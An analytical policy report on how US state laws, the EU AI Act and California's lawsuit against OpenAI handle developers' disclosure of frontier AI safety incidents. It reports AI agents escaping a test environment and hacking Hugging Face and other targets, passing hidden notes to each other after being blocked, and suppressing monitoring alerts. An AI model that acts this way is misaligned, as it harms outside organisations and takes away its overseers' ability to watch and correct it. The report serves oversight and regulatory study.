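AI companies were publishing safety frameworks before any state required them, and a company that broke its own framework risked little more than embarrassment. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to modelrepublic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

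Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A developer that departs from its framework violates the law, and if it then falsely says it followed the framework, that can be a second violation.

Developers still choose what to promise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that the law sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. It could therefore loosen a promise, release a model under the looser version and publish the change up to 30 days later. But telling anyone in the meantime that it had followed its published framework might be misleading.

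A company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less or to promise vaguely. New York's wording may discourage vague promises. Its law requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each required topic, while the California and Illinois laws require only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. New York could argue that a framework too vague to violate doesn't comply with the law.

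### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in February 2026 and again in September of breaking SB 53.

The February complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman had said it was OpenAI's first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying risks. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework calls for special safeguards at that level to keep a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

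OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model hadn't shown this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

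If the wording is ambiguous, OpenAI can argue that it complied with the framework as it understood it, and that its claims of compliance were reasonable even if a court prefers the other reading. But OpenAI wrote the ambiguous text, and it published the clarification with the model, when it already knew which reading the model would satisfy. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a legislature could apply the same rule to frameworks. Without such a rule, a prosecutor might hesitate to bring a case, because judges are reluctant to punish a company for breaking an unclear requirement.

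Ambiguity is a weaker defense against the September complaint. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May, includes risk tiers for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. On its website, OpenAI describes the document as focused on "specific regulatory obligations." *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed in the framework to assessing each new model and assigning it a tier from one to three in every category. The safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September didn't mention the tiers.

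OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance and that the newer document explained how its practices aligned with regulatory requirements. It had evaluated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. In those evaluations, OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest category. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control.

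OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but that wouldn't help it much, because its transparency reports have to summarize the results of assessments it conducts under the framework. If it didn't assign them, it seems to have broken its own commitment. Its best argument is probably that the Preparedness Framework evaluations were the promised assessments under another name, but if the Midas Project is right, that argument fails in the case of loss of control.

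California's ban could also apply to OpenAI's denials, because it covers statements about compliance with a framework. A company could break the ban by telling a reporter that it had complied, if that claim was materially false and the company had no reasonable basis for it.

The Midas Project can't sue for penalties under SB 53, because only California's attorney general can recover them. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny whether it was investigating.

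### What developers must report without a request

The three states require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. The different trigger may matter more than the shorter deadline. A developer in New York can't delay its report by declining to draw the obvious conclusion, as a nuclear company can under the NRC's "identified" limit. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

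Few events qualify, however. The state laws list the same four kinds of incident as H.R. 9925, but weight theft, tampering and loss of control count only if somebody is hurt or killed. Only a model's deception of its developer can qualify before anyone suffers harm. A developer might not have to report that its model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company if nobody got hurt, the damage wasn't catastrophic and the model hadn't deceived the developer.

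The incident rules also don't require developers to correct their reports. Under all three laws, a developer that learns more after its first report "may file an amended report." A developer whose first report was honest but wrong can leave it uncorrected, although repeating the error later might break the ban on misleading statements.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. California lets a developer set another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, while New York requires its regulator to agree. A developer that conducted no assessment has nothing to summarize, but it must have a framework that explains how it assesses internal risks, and must follow it.

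New York could expand these duties without a new statute. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act and can adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could try to write a broader duty to volunteer information, much as the NRC did in 1987. The existing penalties would probably apply to any new report it required, because they cover documents that a large developer must transmit under the Act.

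### What SB 53 lost in the legislature

SB 53 was already a compromise when Senator Scott Wiener introduced it, because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's more ambitious SB 1047 in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers then made further changes to address opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, added the good-faith exception and removed the requirement for independent audits, which Illinois later adopted.

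The change to incident reporting probably damaged candor the most. Lawmakers narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to events that cause harm, so a developer can keep many near misses to itself. These are often the incidents a regulator most needs to hear about, because it can still act before anyone gets hurt.

Lawmakers also removed risk assessments for internal use from the public disclosure requirements, so the state receives confidential summaries instead. Developers may write more frankly in private, but nobody outside the government can check what they write. The Midas Project found the missing risk tiers by comparing public documents, which wouldn't be possible with these summaries.

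Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, although some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, finds that across the states the most demanding proposals have failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. By August 2026, OpenAI itself was arguing that the rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

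### Registration in Illinois and New York

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closer to a license. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its fee. The developer must renew the statement every year, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially.

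Like the registration statement in H.R. 9925, this statement identifies the company but doesn't have to include test results. If the company submits false information, the state's emergency management agency can fine it $1,000 for each day it fails to correct the statement. The agency must give notice and hold a hearing, but it doesn't need the attorney general to bring a lawsuit.

The Illinois Act's good-faith exception applies only to its general ban on misleading statements, so an honest mistake in this filing could lead to a fine. Clark Hill's *Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Creates New Compliance Obligations* (2026), however, mentions the exception in its account of the filing.

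New York has almost the same requirement and the same daily penalty, but a developer renews its statement every two years. A false statement left in place for a full year would cost a developer $365,000 in either state, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company that has to file one. Neither law expressly lets officials refuse or cancel a filing, but both require the statement to contain "all the information required by" the agency. Officials might read this as permission to add questions about safety, although a developer would argue that the list in the statute limits what they can ask.

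Unlike these laws, China's filing rules provide for cancellation. Under Article 33 of its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, regulators cancel a filing if the company obtained it by concealing relevant circumstances or supplying false material. In serious cases they can also order the service to stop updating its content and impose a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The rules apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilize the public, and China also requires generative AI services of that kind to file. The article only covers how a company obtains its filing, so a company that discovered a problem afterward and kept quiet wouldn't violate it.

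### The EU's power to demand complete answers

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can ask providers of general-purpose models for any information it needs to assess their compliance with the AI Act. Under Article 91 of the Act, each formal request must specify the information required and the deadline, and must mention the fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" answers. A provider may answer through its lawyers but remains fully responsible for anything they leave out.

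This is a duty to give complete answers, but the EU also requires companies to provide some information without being asked. Providers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one, and must report serious incidents.

WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times California's limit for a single violation.

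The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the Commission's first choice, with formal powers available if those aren't enough. These powers include ordering model evaluations, imposing fines, and asking a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A formal request probably gives the Commission firmer grounds for a fine than an informal discussion, because it specifies what the company must supply and the possible penalty for a bad answer.

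The AI Office began using these powers within weeks of getting them. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). On September 11, a Commission spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

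Some of the questions concerned failures that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had voluntarily disclosed some documents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found those documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

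The companies may be able to object that the Act doesn't cover models that escape during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Article 91 covers only information that the Commission needs to assess compliance with the Act, so if the Act doesn't apply to an escape during testing, a company could argue that it doesn't have to answer questions about one. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone for an incomplete answer yet, so both this objection and the fines remain untested.

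## What did OpenAI disclose about its 2026 agent incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No state law required OpenAI to report the attack. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, along with other incidents, but chose which ones to disclose and when. In November, California sued the company. The state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control but told the public about only 27.

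### The Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, announcing on July 16 that an automated attacker had broken into its systems and taken more than 17,000 actions within hours. It didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. On July 20 OpenAI disclosed a separate incident, in which an unreleased model had escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The next day OpenAI announced that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

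KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* relays OpenAI's explanation. The company had switched off its models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack. The models broke out of the test environment, then broke into Hugging Face because it might have the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

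OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, which is quick for a company with no legal duty to report. But Hugging Face had already published details and presumably wanted to know who was behind it, so OpenAI might not have been able to keep its role secret for long.

OpenAI's technical report followed on August 26. In it, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. The company said the incident hadn't affected customer data, but Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five of its customers' datasets. OpenAI presumably meant its own customers, in which case both statements are true, but a regulator would want the report to specify whose customers it meant.

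### The incidents that came out later

In September the public learned that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki. OpenAI had reportedly known for weeks. In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed several more incidents and announced a process for disclosing future ones. News reports on September 23 described attempts on other targets. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites these reports and says the targets included a university's digital library and an Australian government healthcare database.

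In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

The wiki incident is probably a better test of OpenAI's candor than the Hugging Face attack, because the reported delay was much longer. A rule like the NRC's, which sets a deadline of two working days, would have made little difference to the Hugging Face disclosure. But it could have brought the wiki incident to a regulator weeks earlier, if someone at OpenAI had recognized that the incident was significant.

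A duty to volunteer information can't help while the developer doesn't know what its agents are doing. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. The NRC's duty to volunteer wouldn't cover missed signs, though Britain's notification rule might.

### Why SB 53 didn't require a report

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state frontier AI laws in force in July. But the state said the attack didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting a critical safety incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

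The attack was a loss of control, but SB 53 counts a loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed. The damage was also far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

The most promising argument that OpenAI should have filed a report is that the models deceived it, since deception can be reportable even if no one is injured. The law expressly excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, and KQED says this exclusion covers the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, so the state could have argued that the exclusion didn't apply. The state would still have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI, rather than just getting past its controls, and that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

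The October monitoring problem looks closer to the definition. If an agent secretly disabled OpenAI's monitoring during ordinary internal work, and the danger was serious enough, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state. It may have done so without telling the public.

New York and Illinois will use the same list of incidents, so a repeat of the Hugging Face attack could fall outside their laws too. OpenAI voluntarily gave the EU's AI Office some documents. Whether it had to report to the EU depends on whether the AI Act covers escapes during testing, which is unsettled.

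KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. A hacked company can therefore have a clearer duty to disclose the incident than the company whose agents hacked it.

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Without a reporting duty, outsiders couldn't tell whether other developers had had no failures or hadn't disclosed them.

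### Attempts to strengthen the law

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law. By September, according to Pho, he said Governor Newsom should have accepted his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047.

After the attack, OpenAI also wrote to Newsom to call for tougher rules under SB 53, including shutdown controls and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's conduct. An auditor might discover an escape that the developer hadn't disclosed, but neither measure by itself requires developers to report escapes. The simplest fix would be to count a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt. That would partly reverse the narrowing lawmakers made before passing SB 53.

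California doesn't appear to have amended SB 53 since the attack. The legislature normally passes no bills between the end of August and December 7, when its new session opens, so any change will probably have to wait until 2027.

### The October 2025 memorandum

California also had leverage over OpenAI because the company began as a nonprofit and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets. He spent a year and a half reviewing OpenAI's plans to reorganize its for-profit business. In October 2025 he agreed not to object, in exchange for the commitments in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said these commitments would ensure that "safety will be prioritized."

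The memorandum works somewhat like a negotiated permit. Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no facts material to his review. The condition applies even to unintentional omissions. If OpenAI had concealed an important fact during the review, the state could argue that it was no longer bound by its side of the deal. But the condition mainly concerns what OpenAI told the state in 2025, so it is a weak basis for demanding information about an attack nine months later.

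The memorandum's strictest continuing duties concern corporate control. OpenAI's nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, such as a sale of control over the for-profit company or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice must include all material facts, or it doesn't count as filed. The attorney general can demand further information and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

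OpenAI must give the state every material fact before it moves its headquarters to Nevada, but the memorandum doesn't expressly require it to disclose safety incidents, such as a model escaping and hacking another company.

The closest thing to such a duty is OpenAI's promise to be available for meetings with the attorney general's office. Senior managers must be available every quarter, or more often if needed, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. OpenAI must also ensure that the office gets "timely information about its operations" and its progress toward its mission. Escaped agents are surely part of its operations, but the promise has no deadline or list of reportable events, and OpenAI could argue that it only has to prepare the office for the next meeting.

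The state may not get two independent accounts from the two sets of meetings either, because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

The memorandum also preserves a safety committee that can require OpenAI to reduce risks, including by halting a model's release. Directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, not the state, hold that power, but OpenAI must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the reorganization, still called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal.

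If OpenAI breaks one of these promises, the attorney general has to take the dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum gives him no power to suspend anything himself.

### California's lawsuit

In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30 (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI's nonprofit and its for-profit company.

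The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. OpenAI had assured people that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. California alleges that it instead used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and failed to follow its own policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) summarizes the more specific allegation that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. No court has yet tested these allegations.

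California makes two legal claims. The first is under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. This claim is easier to prove than ordinary fraud because the state only has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, not that OpenAI knew they were false or that anyone relied on them. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

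The state also alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation by refusing to give details about all the incidents it knew of. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The complaint says the company "failed to substantially comply" with the September subpoena, according to Headwaters Wire.

That allegation is the closest the case comes to a candor duty, but it fits awkwardly with the two claims, because the nuisance claim is about danger and the competition claim is mainly about what OpenAI told the public. California could argue that defying a subpoena is an unlawful business practice, but it has no license condition that would let it stop the company from operating because of a bad answer alone.

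The civil penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000. If it counted each misled customer instead, the sum might be much larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants a court order to stop them.

### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

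According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the complaint contrasts this with 27 incidents that OpenAI had disclosed publicly, which would leave more than 50 undisclosed.

The public knew much less than OpenAI did, but the gap doesn't by itself show that OpenAI deceived anyone. A company can publish 27 incidents without suggesting that there were no others, and some of the rest may have been too minor to interest anyone outside the company. The state's case would be much stronger if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a complete list, or had used the small number to reassure people about its testing, because the disclosure would then have been a half-truth.

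What OpenAI told the state matters more for a duty of candor toward a regulator. OpenAI allegedly gave investigators the total number of incidents but not the details. A total may alarm a regulator, but it doesn't show whether the incidents had a common cause or whether OpenAI had fixed it. If the regulator had asked for a description of each incident, a company that gave only the total could be in breach of a duty to give complete answers.

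### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address what its models did. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company lists a detailed technical report, an independent report that it commissioned and published, notices to affected organizations and stronger safeguards. It also says it created a framework for identifying and disclosing further misalignment, meaning agents acting against the company's instructions or goals. It told reporters that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

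These steps count in OpenAI's favor. A company determined to hide everything wouldn't have commissioned and published an independent report, or given investigators the number that became the most damaging fact in the complaint. OpenAI also had less than seven weeks between the September subpoena and the lawsuit, and companies often spend longer than that negotiating what a broad subpoena covers.

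But in the statement, as Smalley and Boone quote it, OpenAI doesn't answer the allegation about the subpoenas or explain the gap between the two figures. Publishing a good report on the Hugging Face attack also doesn't satisfy a request for information about the other incidents.

OpenAI also complains that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It has a point, because a developer that discloses its failures gives prosecutors more evidence than one that stays silent. The state can reply that OpenAI's agents attacked another company on a large scale. Other developers also face scrutiny. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Four days before California sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed a separate suit under the same competition law against OpenAI,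 Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies.

### What a licensing agency could have ordered

California sued OpenAI almost four months after the company named its models as the attackers. By comparison, the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, with immediate effect. The lawsuit had no such immediate effect, and the court doesn't appear to have ruled on anything yet. Six days after the filing, Attorney General Bonta repeated in a newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags," according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

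The difference is mainly in legal power. California's motor vehicle department could withhold Cruise's permits until the company explained its incomplete disclosure. If OpenAI gives an incomplete answer to a subpoena, Bonta has to ask a judge to order a better one, and OpenAI can keep training and selling models in the meantime. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint says OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25. The pause was voluntary and ended on October 1, the day after Bonta served the subpoena.

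The slower process protects OpenAI if the state is wrong. Cruise had to stop before it could argue its case, while OpenAI can contest the state's account before a judge orders it to change anything. If California wins, the judge could also require OpenAI to report future incidents to the state. That would be close to a candor condition, but it would apply only to OpenAI and would come only after a lawsuit.

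A license would have helped only if it covered testing. The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal OpenAI evaluation, and one of the models involved was unreleased, so a law that required approval only before release might not have given a regulator any control over the experiment. The SAFE AI Act's proposed checks before internal deployment would apply earlier, but they might still not cover an evaluation run before the company puts a model to work. To cover a future escape like this one, a candor condition would have to apply from the time a developer starts training and testing a model.

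## Can regulators check a developer's account against raw logs?

OpenAI supplied California's figure of more than 80 losses of control. To check it, the state would need raw logs, the original machine records of what the agents did. Robotaxi regulators have some rights to records like these, but regulators of frontier AI mostly have to ask for them case by case. The logs are also harder to interpret than a crash video.

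### How access changes the incentive

A company with a $10 million safety failure saves money on average by hiding it if the regulator is unlikely to find out. Suppose the law adds a penalty for hiding the failure, on top of the $10 million. If the chance of discovery is *q*, hiding costs more on average than disclosing only when the penalty exceeds $10 million × (1 − *q*)/*q*.

To deter this company, the penalty has to exceed $90 million if the chance of discovery is one in ten, $10 million if it is one in two, and about $1.1 million if it is nine in ten. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would therefore deter it only if the state caught more than about 91% of omissions. Access to logs raises the chance of discovery, so smaller penalties can be enough to deter.

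The calculation treats the company as a single decision-maker weighing risks, but the people inside it face different risks. An engineer who knows that a regulator may read the test transcript has a better reason to object when a manager wants to leave the test out of the company's account.

### What robotaxi regulators receive

NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, starts with companies' own crash reports. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a serious crash if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was engaged within 30 seconds of it. Cruise had one day under the earlier version. Companies must also file monthly reports of less serious crashes involving driverless cars.

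The time to report starts when the company has notice of the crash, and a news story or a lawsuit counts as notice even if the company hasn't verified it. This gives a company much less room to delay than the NRC's "identified" limit does. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost up to $27,874 a day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA can then request more information. In August 2025 it opened an audit of Tesla after finding that the company had filed numerous crash reports with delays of several months or more (Shepardson, 2025). Tesla said the delays came from a data-collection problem that it had fixed (Claims Journal, 2025). NHTSA could spot the delays by comparing two dates in Tesla's reports, but that comparison can't reveal a crash that Tesla never reported.

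A newer audit is closer to what an AI regulator would need, because it checks the evidence for a company's claim as well as the claim itself. In September 2026 Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, after certifying that it met federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an examination of the process and technical data behind that certification (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

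California updated its rules in April 2026. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a driverless car must record sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, in a read-only format, and the manufacturer must keep the data for three years. The DMV can also demand video and the braking and steering commands the software issued. In the Cruise case, the dragging happened after the impact, so the 30-second window wouldn't have guaranteed a record of it. A similar rule for AI agents should also cover what happens after an incident.

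Companies must also send the DMV quarterly reports on miles driven and on cars that got stuck in traffic. Previously, the DMV learned about stuck cars only from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A company with no stuck cars must say so, which means that a company that wants to hide an incident has to file a false statement instead of staying silent.

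Police officers can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks traffic law. After a traffic stop, they leave the notice in the car, and the manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours. The California State Assembly points out that the police don't have to send the DMV their own copy. The manufacturer therefore controls a record that the DMV could have used to check on it.

The DMV can now suspend a permit, normally with 30 days' notice, if a company submits incorrect or misleading information in any report or fails to answer a request for information.

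### The dispute over redactions

NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but companies can ask it to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its approved operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, reports that Tesla redacts the written account in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none.

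NHTSA still gets the full text of Tesla's reports, so the redactions only limit checking by outsiders. Lambert and colleagues have been matching the redacted reports to fatal crashes in local news, using fields that remain visible, such as the city, time and vehicle. Because news stories are an independent record, this method could also reveal a fatal crash that a company never reported.

In May 2026 Tesla removed the redactions from all 17 of its robotaxi crash accounts. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* found that the automated system wasn't at fault in most of them. The accounts also revealed that remote human operators had driven cars into a metal fence in one crash and a construction barricade in another. Electrek (2026) notes that Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote operators take over, so outsiders can't calculate how often they crash. Outsiders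 also couldn't calculate an AI developer's incident rate from its incident count unless the developer reported how many times it ran its agents.

### What records would an AI developer have?

A frontier developer has no single equivalent of the crash video. It has several kinds of records, each useful for checking different claims:

| Record | What it could confirm or refute | Size and sensitivity | How long it is likely to last |
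|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation transcripts | How often the developer ran a test, for how long and with what result | Manageable amounts of text, but may include working cyberattacks or weapons advice | Cheap to keep for years |
| Agent action logs | Whether an agent left its test environment, what it reached and when | Very large in total; may contain passwords, code and customers' data | Cheap per run, but the volume is a reason to delete them |
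| Training-run records | When training started and stopped, and whether the model on sale is the one the developer tested | Summaries are small; saved copies of the model are huge and extremely valuable to thieves | Developers may delete old copies to save space |
| Incident channels, such as staff chats and tickets | When employees learned of a problem and how serious they thought it was | Small, but mixed with personal and legal matters | Chat systems may delete messages automatically |
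| Internal risk assessments | Whether the summary sent to the state matches the original | Small, but may describe weak safeguards | Final versions usually survive; drafts may not |

Training-run records could show, for instance, whether OpenAI really paused training of its most capable models between September 25 and October 1.

Developers largely decide how long to keep these records. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes two retention rules in the Illinois law. A developer that redacts its transparency report must keep the unredacted information for five years, and it must keep its audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. A developer could obey both rules and still delete the test transcripts behind those documents. A candor condition should set a retention period for the logs as well.

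The Hugging Face attack shows how much agent logs can contain. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages in shared files since May. OpenAI found the messages and removed the agents' ability to post them in early July. The agents then began creating folders with messages as their names, and they broke into Hugging Face days later.

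Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release redacted traces, the step-by-step records of what the agents did. He called analyzing such records "101 of agent monitoring." The traces would let outsiders test OpenAI's account, whereas a written report contains only what the company selected. But they might teach other people how to break in, even after redaction. A regulator that kept the traces secure could read them in full without that risk.

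### Disclosures that somebody can check

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a report on the models that developers use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or generating training data. Developers would update it every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The paper gives priority to four disclosures:

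- what worrying behavior the developer monitors and how it plans to respond
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- what safeguards it has
- what share of changes to its training system a human expert reviews, and how

The last is probably the easiest to check, because software teams normally keep a history of every change and who approved it. A regulator could count the approvals but couldn't be sure that the expert had read each change. An approval ten seconds after somebody submitted 2,000 lines of code would suggest that the expert hadn't read them.

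Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify such reports, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because developers' published frameworks create a written record that regulators can consult later. This seems optimistic, since someone can use the record to expose a false claim only if they have other evidence to compare it with.

Their paper also describes a better safeguard. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. Separately, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A regulator can't rely on arrangements like these if developers are free to end them.

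### Who can demand the records?

The EU has the broadest powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires providers to prepare. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when the provider's answers aren't enough or when the office is investigating systemic risks. The office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, and a provider that refuses access can be fined.

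The AI Office could test a model to disprove a developer's claim that the model can't carry out a cyberattack. But the Office would need transcripts and staff messages to find out whether the developer had already seen the model carry one out months earlier.

American states can subpoena records, but California's dispute with OpenAI shows that a company may answer with mostly public material and leave the state to seek a court order.

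From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. Levi and colleagues write that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, assess the company's internal controls and explain each departure from the law. Such standards normally require an auditor to gather evidence rather than accept management's word, so the auditor should have grounds to ask for logs.

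The state will see less. According to Morrison Foerster, the developer publishes a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days and sends the state the same version. Under H.R. 9925, the auditor would instead send its assessment to the government and the developer at the same time. The Illinois attorney general could presumably subpoena the full report, but would first have to suspect that the redactions hid something important.

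### A reconciliation check

Suppose a developer's agents complete a million runs in three months, and each run produces 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments). The logs would total roughly 400 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 2,500 working years to read them all, so the regulator has to take a sample.

The developer's monitoring software raised alerts on 2,000 of the runs, and the developer reported 20 losses of control. The regulator picks 200 alerts at random and reads the logs. Six of the logs show a loss of control under the legal definition, but the developer's report includes only two of those six.

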